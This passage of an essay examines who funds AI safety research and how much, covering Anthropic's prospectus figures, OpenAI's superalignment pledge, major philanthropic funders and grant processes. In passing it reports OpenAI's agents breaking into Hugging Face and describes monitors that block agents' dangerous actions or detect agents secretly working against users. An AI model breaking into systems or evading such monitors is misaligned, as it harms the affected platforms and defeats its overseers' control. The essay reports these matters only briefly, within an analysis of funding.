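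Stanford HAI's country figures need more caution. American papers on responsible AI fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while Chinese ones rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI notes that this fits China's lead in AI publishing generally. But American output halved while the total grew by 19%, a drop so abrupt that a change in the data seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in the research.

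Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, so a count of general AI conferences can easily miss their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected all 1,770 papers that two of these, AIES and FAccT, had published since 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the output of 35 organisations and various individuals. The two totals are almost the same, but they depend on where the researchers looked, so they don't show that the fields are equally large. For example, the ethics set leaves out law and philosophy journals, and the safety set leaves out blog posts, where safety researchers often discuss new results.

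### Papers compared with money

AI safety's share of papers is much larger than its share of money. In 2025, safety papers made up 6.1% of the papers at the three machine-learning conferences, while charitable giving for AI safety equalled 0.41% of American businesses' estimated spending on AI research and development. Part of the gap exists because most business spending goes on developing products, which seldom leads to a paper. Safety papers may also be cheaper to produce.

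Another reason is that safety donors pay for only some of the research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The paper estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, which would barely change the result. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most frequently named charity, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

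Most of the recent growth has come from people with no visible tie to the specialist donors. Their universities, employers or general research grants presumably paid for the work. Some of them might have done much the same work without calling it safety research, since research on interpretability and robustness is also useful for ordinary engineering. Some of the safety papers also have authors who work at AI companies, including 107 with authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic.

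## How much do AI companies spend on safety research?

AI companies fund their own researchers' safety papers from research budgets that outsiders can rarely examine. The most useful figures come from Anthropic, which disclosed its accounts when it applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic budgeted $9.74 billion for research and development in the first half of 2026, more than any of seven big drug companies, including Merck and Pfizer, according to an R&D World chart beside Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the period at $16.286 billion, so the research and development budget equaled about 60% of revenue.

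Anthropic spent the $8.945 billion in that title on compute and infrastructure, for customers as well as research. The research budget is larger than this, so at least $800 million of it must have gone to something else, such as salaries.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from the share prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and 73% respectively, went to research and model development, but also to free users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to the company's own staff. Research alone therefore had a smaller share, which an outside estimate cited by Gan puts at about 60% in 2025.

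In a separate post published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12%.

The 6% figure is only a rough guide because it covers one week, and a large training run starting or ending that week could have changed it a lot. Gan adds that the figure depends on "best-effort" labels. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it probably had to work out safety's share afterwards. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家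 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share of researchers' time could therefore be well above 6%.

No outsider has yet been required to confirm the number. Anthropic announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

### What 6% might be worth

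Combining the 6% with the company's accounts gives a rough cost. The answer depends on how much of the compute counts as research.

| What the 6% applies to, first half of 2026 | Amount | Implied safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all compute and infrastructure | $4.47 billion | $268 million |
| 73% of it, the least that did not serve paying customers | $6.53 billion | $392 million |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $537 million |
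| The whole research and development budget | $9.74 billion | $584 million |

Spending on safety compute was probably between the figures in the first two rows. If research used 60% of compute, as in the estimate for 2025, safety compute cost about $320 million in six months. The last row also includes staff, on the assumption that safety's share of salaries is the same as its share of compute. Its share of salaries is probably higher.

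Doubling $320 million gives about $640 million for the year, more than the $566 million that Manifund recorded from all safety donors in 2025. The $640 million estimate may be too low, because Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.56 billion in the second.

The popular claim that safety gets less than 1% of the money may no longer hold for research spending. If American business research in AI grew by another 46% in 2026, it would reach about $203 billion. Charitable giving of $1.38 billion to $1.85 billion, plus $640 million from Anthropic, would be 1.0% to 1.2% of that. This calculation is as rough as the one for 2025, but it leaves out the cost of Anthropic's safety staff and all safety spending by OpenAI and Google.

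Safety work also costs Anthropic sales, a loss that doesn't appear in a research budget. The company states in the prospectus that demand for compute has exceeded supply, so the chips that ran safety experiments could often have served customers instead. In the first half of 2026, compute for paying customers brought in an average of at least $6.70 of revenue per dollar spent. At that rate, $320 million of safety compute could have earned more than $2 billion, although extra customers might well have paid less. Anthropic also reports delaying releases and limiting access to new models so that safety measures could keep up.

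Anthropic has reasons to describe its safety spending differently to different audiences. Investors might see heavy spending as a drain on profits, while the public and regulators might welcome it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was trying to sound like a normal business and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". Anthropic's legal form leaves the amount to its directors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

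### OpenAI and Google

The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's leaked audited statement for 2025, and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Estimates cited by Gan suggest that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. None of these figures separates safety research from other research.

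Google DeepMind's spending is harder to isolate because it belongs to Alphabet, whose accounts also cover search, phones and self-driving cars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates of the compute that DeepMind and four other developers use for research, training and serving customers. Safety experiments would fall under research or training, along with work that makes models more powerful.

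Applying Anthropic's 6% to its competitors would be a guess. Anthropic's founders made safety a stated purpose of the company, so its share may be unusually high. But a competitor with a larger compute budget could devote a smaller share to safety and still spend more on it in total.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known commitment by an AI company was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It set up a "superalignment" team led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike.

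Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. These accounts come largely from one side of a dispute, but Leike was in a good position to know what his team received. OpenAI had until July 2027 to keep its promise, so a slow start alone would not have broken it.

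Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team would have received much less than 20% of the company's compute, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units and OpenAI's compute then doubled every year, the company would have had 800 units by July 2026, and the promised 20 would have been 2.5% of them. If OpenAI meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, the team would have been entitled to five units a year, or about 0.6% of the compute in 2026. Actual growth may have been faster or slower. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, and at that pace a fixed amount of compute shrinks to a quarter of its original share within a year.

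In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, let independent auditors assess their controls, and have a board committee oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. Auditors could therefore find that a company had complied however little it spent on that research.

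### Counting publications and people

Without budget figures, outsiders have tried to judge companies by what they publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog for 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's for 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which started in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to show how the share of safety research had changed at each company.

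OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as "the safety company" came mostly from "the 2023 era", and that people judging by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The evidence for this is weak. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so one extra safety post could raise its share noticeably. The companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. A title also gives little information, and a short announcement on a company's front page counts as much as a research paper. For that reason, Finke advised readers to discount the gap between DeepMind and the other two.

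Readers who discussed Finke's study raised two more serious problems. The first is that the study left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety results. Including it would raise Anthropic's safety share and might remove the decline, and Finke agreed that a second version should add it. The second is that all three companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, which inflates safety's share of their published work, as it does in the wider counts of papers. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

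Counting safety staff avoids some of these problems but misses most of the cost. Olson's guess about the size of the industry's safety teams implied a cost of about $180 million a year. Anthropic probably spent more than that on safety compute alone in the first half of 2026. A company could therefore increase its safety spending substantially without hiring anyone, or keep its safety team the same size but give it too little compute.

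### Where safety work ends and product work begins

Companies decide for themselves what to call safety, which gives them a lot of latitude in classifying work such as training a model to follow instructions. After its main training, a language model only continues text, so it may well respond to a request for a cake recipe with a list of similar questions. To change this, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. Next, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well.

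Training a model on human feedback makes it do more of what people intend, which is the aim of alignment research, and can teach it to refuse to help build a weapon. It also makes the model much easier to sell. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. A developer that spends $100 million on such training could therefore reasonably record all or none of it as safety spending.

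One way to decide what counts as safety spending is to ask whether a company with no interest in safety would have paid for the work anyway. It clearly would have paid for instruction training, so most of the $100 million belongs with product development. An experiment on whether a model hides its aims from its testers would more often count as safety, since it gives customers nothing they can use straight away. Some cases are still hard to classify, because customers also want models that don't deceive them or delete their files.

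Spending on monitoring may not all count as research. Anthropic runs a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the company examined more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so most serious. This monitoring clearly serves safety, but most of it is routine operation. Whether it belongs in a spending total depends on whether the total covers only safety research or all safety work.

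The overlap between safety and capability research affects policy as well as how spending is counted. Gan simulated a regulator that must set the shares of compute for safety research, capability research and customers before it knows how safety research works. In the main version, not knowing which conditions applied raised the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with the best informed choice. Learning whether safety work also advanced capability removed that gap, but learning whether safety research was weak did not reduce it. The exact numbers come from an assumed scenario, but the reason is more general. If safety work also speeds up progress, moving compute into it delays new models less, so the regulator can assign more compute to safety.

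Better records could narrow the disagreement. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long, and then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. They argue that a company could cheat a basic version of this system, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check whether capability research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example, but it might be too imprecise for safety research, which takes only about 6% of research compute at Anthropic.

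### What companies give to outsiders

Companies also fund outside researchers. Their main joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum. It raised just over $10 million, some of it from charities and Jaan Tallinn. The fund chose its latest 11 grants from more than 100 proposals, and they averaged a little over $450,000. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools.

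The Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund and said it would use the "remaining funds" for narrow projects on urgent problems. It announced no new contributions at the time, so the fund may run out.

The fund is tiny compared with what its backers spend on their own research. Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on research and development in the first half of 2026, or the equivalent of the whole fund in less than five hours. Its in-house safety compute for those six months probably cost more than 30 times what all four companies and their charitable partners had put into the fund.

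NVIDIA has made a much larger promise of $250 million of compute for British safety research, worth about $50 million a year. Groups led by Oxford University and University College London, along with Imperial College, will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but in mid-October 2026 NVIDIA had not chosen the companies or settled the terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). NVIDIA also plans to invest in five British start-ups, but those investments shouldn't count as safety funding because the start-ups' work includes drug design and quantum computing.

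A share of $50 million in computing could let a university group run experiments that no ordinary grant would cover. Anthropic spent roughly that full amount on compute and infrastructure every day in the first half of 2026, so if NVIDIA delivers everything it has promised, the British researchers will get about one day of Anthropic's computing each year.

Anthropic, too, gives far more in services than in cash. Its Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model called Claude Mythos. Buntz reported that the company committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups for the project. This work protects ordinary software from attack, so at most part of it is research on making AI itself safe.

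## What do charities fund, and where does their money come from?

Charities pay for much of the safety research outside AI companies. In 2014, when Hibbard wrote about MIRI, the whole safety field received a few million dollars a year. By 2025 donors were giving more than half a billion dollars a year, most of it from a few people who made their fortunes in technology.

### From MIRI to the collapse of FTX

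In the early 2010s MIRI raised roughly $1 million a year, partly through fundraising drives in which larger donors matched smaller donors' gifts. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was among its biggest donors.

The field's first large gift came in January 2015, when Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. That July, the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied about $1.2 million of the $7 million, which leaves about $5.8 million of Musk's promised $10 million in these first awards.

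Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder. Its grants for technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $81.7 million in 2021. It also helped start institutions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received $5.6 million over two years from 2016, and CSET, the Georgetown centre that later counted safety papers, began in 2019 with $55 million over five years.

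A second big donor appeared briefly in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. By August the fund had made $18.7 million of identifiable grants to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund stopped paying, and some recipients had to return money.

FTX was an important second donor to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. In 2022 Redwood received $6.6 million from FTX and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy, so FTX provided 38% of their combined funding. Open Philanthropy's funding fell to $5.3 million the following year.

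### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund gives the following figures for six of the largest funders and for Schmidt Sciences, a smaller one that mainly supports university research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
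| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A non-profit with a 26% stake in OpenAI |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors in several countries |

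Forecasts of funding for 2026 can change quickly. In August 2026 Manifund expected $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By November it had cut its Longview forecast by 43% and more than doubled its forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors also may not follow through on their plans. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have arrived.

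The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially hard to interpret. In June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. There is no public list of the grants, so the share that will pay for safety research could be large or quite small. Safety researchers also have no way to apply for the grants.

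### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, and other ways of counting its grants give similar shares. The share is 69% using its own figure of $351 million, and 67% counting only its main AI fund.

Economists often measure a market's concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For donations to AI safety in 2025, that number was about 1.8, so the field depended slightly more on its main donor than if two donors had each given half.

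Under the plans for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to 54% and the equivalent number of funders would rise to three. Its share would be 38% if we counted only the $527 million of grants that it has recorded or announced. That is probably too low, because it compares part of a year for Coefficient with full-year plans for almost every other funder.

The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for sharing the cost of grants. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down may therefore find that Moskovitz is also a donor to the next two funders they try.

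Coefficient itself said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that relying on a few major philanthropists creates fragility and gaps, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Researchers whose ideas one or two large donors dislike have few other places to seek funding.

Small donors can't currently fill those gaps. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepts gifts of any size, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The fund didn't set out to spend all of this on AI, but even the full amount would have been less than 0.3% of that year's giving to AI safety. Longview is now closing the fund.

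### What the grants pay for

Much of the money supports organisations rather than single experiments. Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. In 2026 it announced $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. It has also invited people to found new safety organisations, offering funding that starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million as an organisation grows.

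Grants of this kind can pay for outside scrutiny of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts Redwood's grant from Coefficient at $36 million, which may be one year's share of the larger sum. Redwood could do this work without relying on OpenAI for income, though it needed OpenAI's permission to see what had happened.

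BlueDot Impact makes very small grants to individuals. By November 2026 it had given 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, for projects, travel and events. Another 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, supported people leaving other careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity. These grants may help people become researchers, but most don't directly fund research.

Schmidt Sciences is more like an ordinary science funder. Its first programme awarded just over $10 million to 27 academic projects, or about $370,000 each. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and others in offering up to $10 million for work on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Most of its wider AI programme aims to make AI useful or speed up its progress, so it funds both safety and capability research.

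Other donors spend heavily on policy. Tallinn wants to fund work on liability laws, ways to switch AI systems off, and limits on the speed of AI development. He has also offered at least $5 million towards a prize for getting rival AI companies to inspect each other's security. Astralis supports cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China. Macroscopic is interested in the misuse of AI, the possible welfare of AI systems, and how advanced systems might cooperate with each other.

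### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside "recommenders" to assess applications, then combines their scores with the funders' preferences. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve recommenders; the other three chose to stay anonymous. Tallinn was the only funder that year. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI, the midpoint between a strict count and a generous one.

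For each applicant, recommenders estimate how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew. Software then uses these estimates to assign each additional dollar where it would do the most good.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between a laboratory and a legal project. She gives the laboratory's first dollar ten points and the legal project's first dollar six, and each score falls by one point for every $50,000 the recipient gets. The laboratory gets the first $200,000, because its score stays above six until then. The two split the remaining $100,000 equally, so the laboratory ends up with $250,000 and the legal project with $50,000.

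Recommenders reach different conclusions, and the funders decide how much to rely on each of them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, numerical inputs from both groups determine the final sums. This makes disagreement easier to handle than in a committee that must reach a consensus. One enthusiastic recommender can secure a grant for an unusual project if a funder trusts them enough.

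In Lightcone Commons, which uses technology from the same process, two funders who want to support the same project each pay in proportion to their total giving in the round. Its launch announcement listed $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz, so for a $300,000 project that both wanted, Tallinn would pay $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, which pays for careful work but also gives them a reason to favour larger grants.

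For its main round in 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a general track of $10 million to $20 million, with six recommenders. It also planned two smaller tracks, one on freedom and one on fairness, of $2 million to $4 million each. Every eligible application went through all three tracks, as described in the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

By mid-October the fund was recommending $63.13 million for 115 grants, more than twice the $28 million upper end of its estimate. Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The table shows how the money was divided among the tracks.

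| Track | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | none | $10.40 million |

The last row appears to average the human recommenders' scores. The Freedom Track received almost eight times the maximum the fund had expected, so an applicant who judged their chances by the published budgets would have been badly misled.

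The round also caused a dispute about who had the final say over grants. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the process, admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended, saying it did not want to support people who spread messages advocating violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

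For difficult cases, the company asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Four have been publicly named, including the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The company later clarified that the panel could not approve or veto grants, and that its own earlier messages had wrongly suggested it could. In October the fund withdrew its recommendation for a grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received a smaller, faster grant.

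These faster grants also make the process less open than it looks. About 40 people can approve them, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, and an approval guarantees the application a place in the next full round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received such an approval, so most applicants need to convince one of the 40 before recommenders see their work.

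### Charities that fund ethics and social effects

A different group of charities pays for work on AI ethics. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. Much of it went to research centres at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The fund was about twice as large as Open Philanthropy's giving for technical safety that year, excluding its $30 million grant to OpenAI, but was meant to last for several years.

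Large American foundations have since made bigger pledges. In November 2023, ten of them announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, committed $500 million over five years. Several foundations belong to both groups, so the two sums may overlap.

If Humanity AI spends its money evenly, it will give $100 million a year, about a quarter of Coefficient's safety giving in 2025 and 18% of the total in Manifund's table. The gap in research funding is probably wider, because the coalition also supports education, the arts, journalism and workers' interests. One member, the Siegel Family Endowment (2026), announced $27.9 million of grants for learning, work and community infrastructure in November 2026, and only part of that is likely to fund research on AI.

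The OpenAI Foundation's community grants also address AI's social effects in a broad sense, but most of the money does not fund ethics research. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million, following a first fund of the same size in 2025. The recipients provide local services, art or journalism, and can decide whether to use AI. Adding these grants to a research total would double the apparent size of Humanity AI's annual giving in a year when both funds paid out.

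Some funders of AI safety research also support ethics research, and vice versa. Coefficient has offered $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund chose Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who studied the divide between safety and ethics research, as recommenders for its Fairness Track in 2025. In the other direction, the Packard Foundation, which is part of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 for meetings where scientists from different countries discuss the risks of AI, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page.

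These exceptions are small, but they weaken the claim that safety donors only take money away from ethics. The two groups of charities mostly draw on different fortunes. If Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety, Ford and MacArthur would not have more money, and he might well give his to malaria prevention instead.

### Dependence on AI companies' shares

Most charitable funding for AI safety now comes from older technology fortunes. Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook, Tallinn at Skype and Eric Schmidt at Google. Much of the money that charities expect to receive would come from shares in the companies whose products safety researchers study.

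Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the initial price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Their pledges do not appear to be legally binding and do not specify the timing or the causes. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

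Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the plan needed shareholders' approval. The fund could receive another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level, if the board agreed.

The Axios journalist Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use this $75 billion fund for other kinds of giving. It has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possibility. Employees' gifts may matter more to outside safety researchers than the fund. Anthropic offered to match each dollar early staff donated with three of its own, and about half of its employees take part in donation matching.

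Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion. Both figures cover giving to all causes. If AI safety received 1% of Berger's total, it would gain $400 million a year, roughly what Coefficient gave in 2025.

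Stan argues that this makes independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' market value. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to $56 billion. Charities might then have to lay off researchers they had hired in expectation of those gifts, much as some had to cut back after FTX collapsed.

Rising share prices create a subtler conflict of interest for donors who own shares in AI companies. For example, a donor with most of their wealth in Anthropic shares would lose money if a campaign won a law delaying the company's next model by a year. That donor might prefer to fund technical research that helps Anthropic release the model safely. This preference could affect which work gets done without anyone giving an instruction. Donors who sell their shares early, or give them to an independent foundation with other assets,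 would have less reason to avoid funding such a campaign.

Similar conflicts already exist. The commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on technical projects, including its rating method. The commentary accepts that three downgrades by SaferAI suggest its ratings are not simply lenient, but objects that no rule requires SaferAI to disclose the connection. This objection seems fair, because readers can allow for a possible bias only if they know about it.

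Astralis has one of the stricter funding policies. It takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy, so it can't draw on the fortunes that are now growing fastest.

### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies public debate about technology, thinks donors have built a political movement to spread fear of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, Fortune, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt describes the hundreds of groups on her map as an "inflated ecosystem" that grew from the top down. The total on her October 2026 map is $2.879 billion.

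A sum of that size is believable. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants going back to 2007. But a total built up over many years is a poor guide to what the movement spends now, and it can combine money charities have received with money they have given away.

One of Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals did combine them. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she added the Future of Life Institute's $665 million to earlier sums of $500 million and $883 million, for totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million came from Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency. The gift is relevant to the institute's potential influence, but the institute's published grants for 2025 equalled about 1% of it.

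In November 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a stronger accusation, that "propaganda money" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The poll doesn't support that conclusion. The two countries differ in their news media, politics and economic experience, any of which could affect attitudes to AI. If donors had created the distrust, Americans would probably also worry mainly about extinction, the donors' main concern. A student blogger told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses. These fears are closer to the subjects of ethics research, which the safety donors have funded much less.

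Weiss-Blatt is right that a small, overlapping group controls much of the money. Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have assessed grants for both. But the arguments over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round make a tightly run campaign seem unlikely. The funders also want different things. Tallinn supports strict limits on AI development, while Coefficient has funded a great deal of technical research, including at companies that develop AI.

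Coefficient told Roytburg that it believed AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Its other spending makes it hard to portray Coefficient as hostile to technology or concerned only with AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, have committed $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The commitment for 2026 is $1 billion, the same as Coefficient's planned allocation to all catastrophic risks.

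Some critics object more to the donors' values than to their methods. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. The remark has little to do with how AI research is funded, but there is a reasonable worry behind the attack. When one couple provides most of a field's money, their moral views strongly affect which dangers researchers study, and the public has no say in it.

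Coefficient has tried to remove one possible conflict of interest. It invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and its policy grants could affect what those companies are worth. Since October 2026, its default has been to give any shares it receives from such investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will normally keep a financial interest in the companies. Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

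The rule is an improvement because it prevents Coefficient from profiting directly, but Coefficient could still benefit from the companies' success. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and has promised $2 billion more for malaria programmes. If the donated shares did well, it could later spend less of its own money on mosquito nets and more on something else. The rule also doesn't cover the donors' personal fortunes or the shares that Anthropic's founders have yet to give away.

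## What do military sponsors fund, and why?

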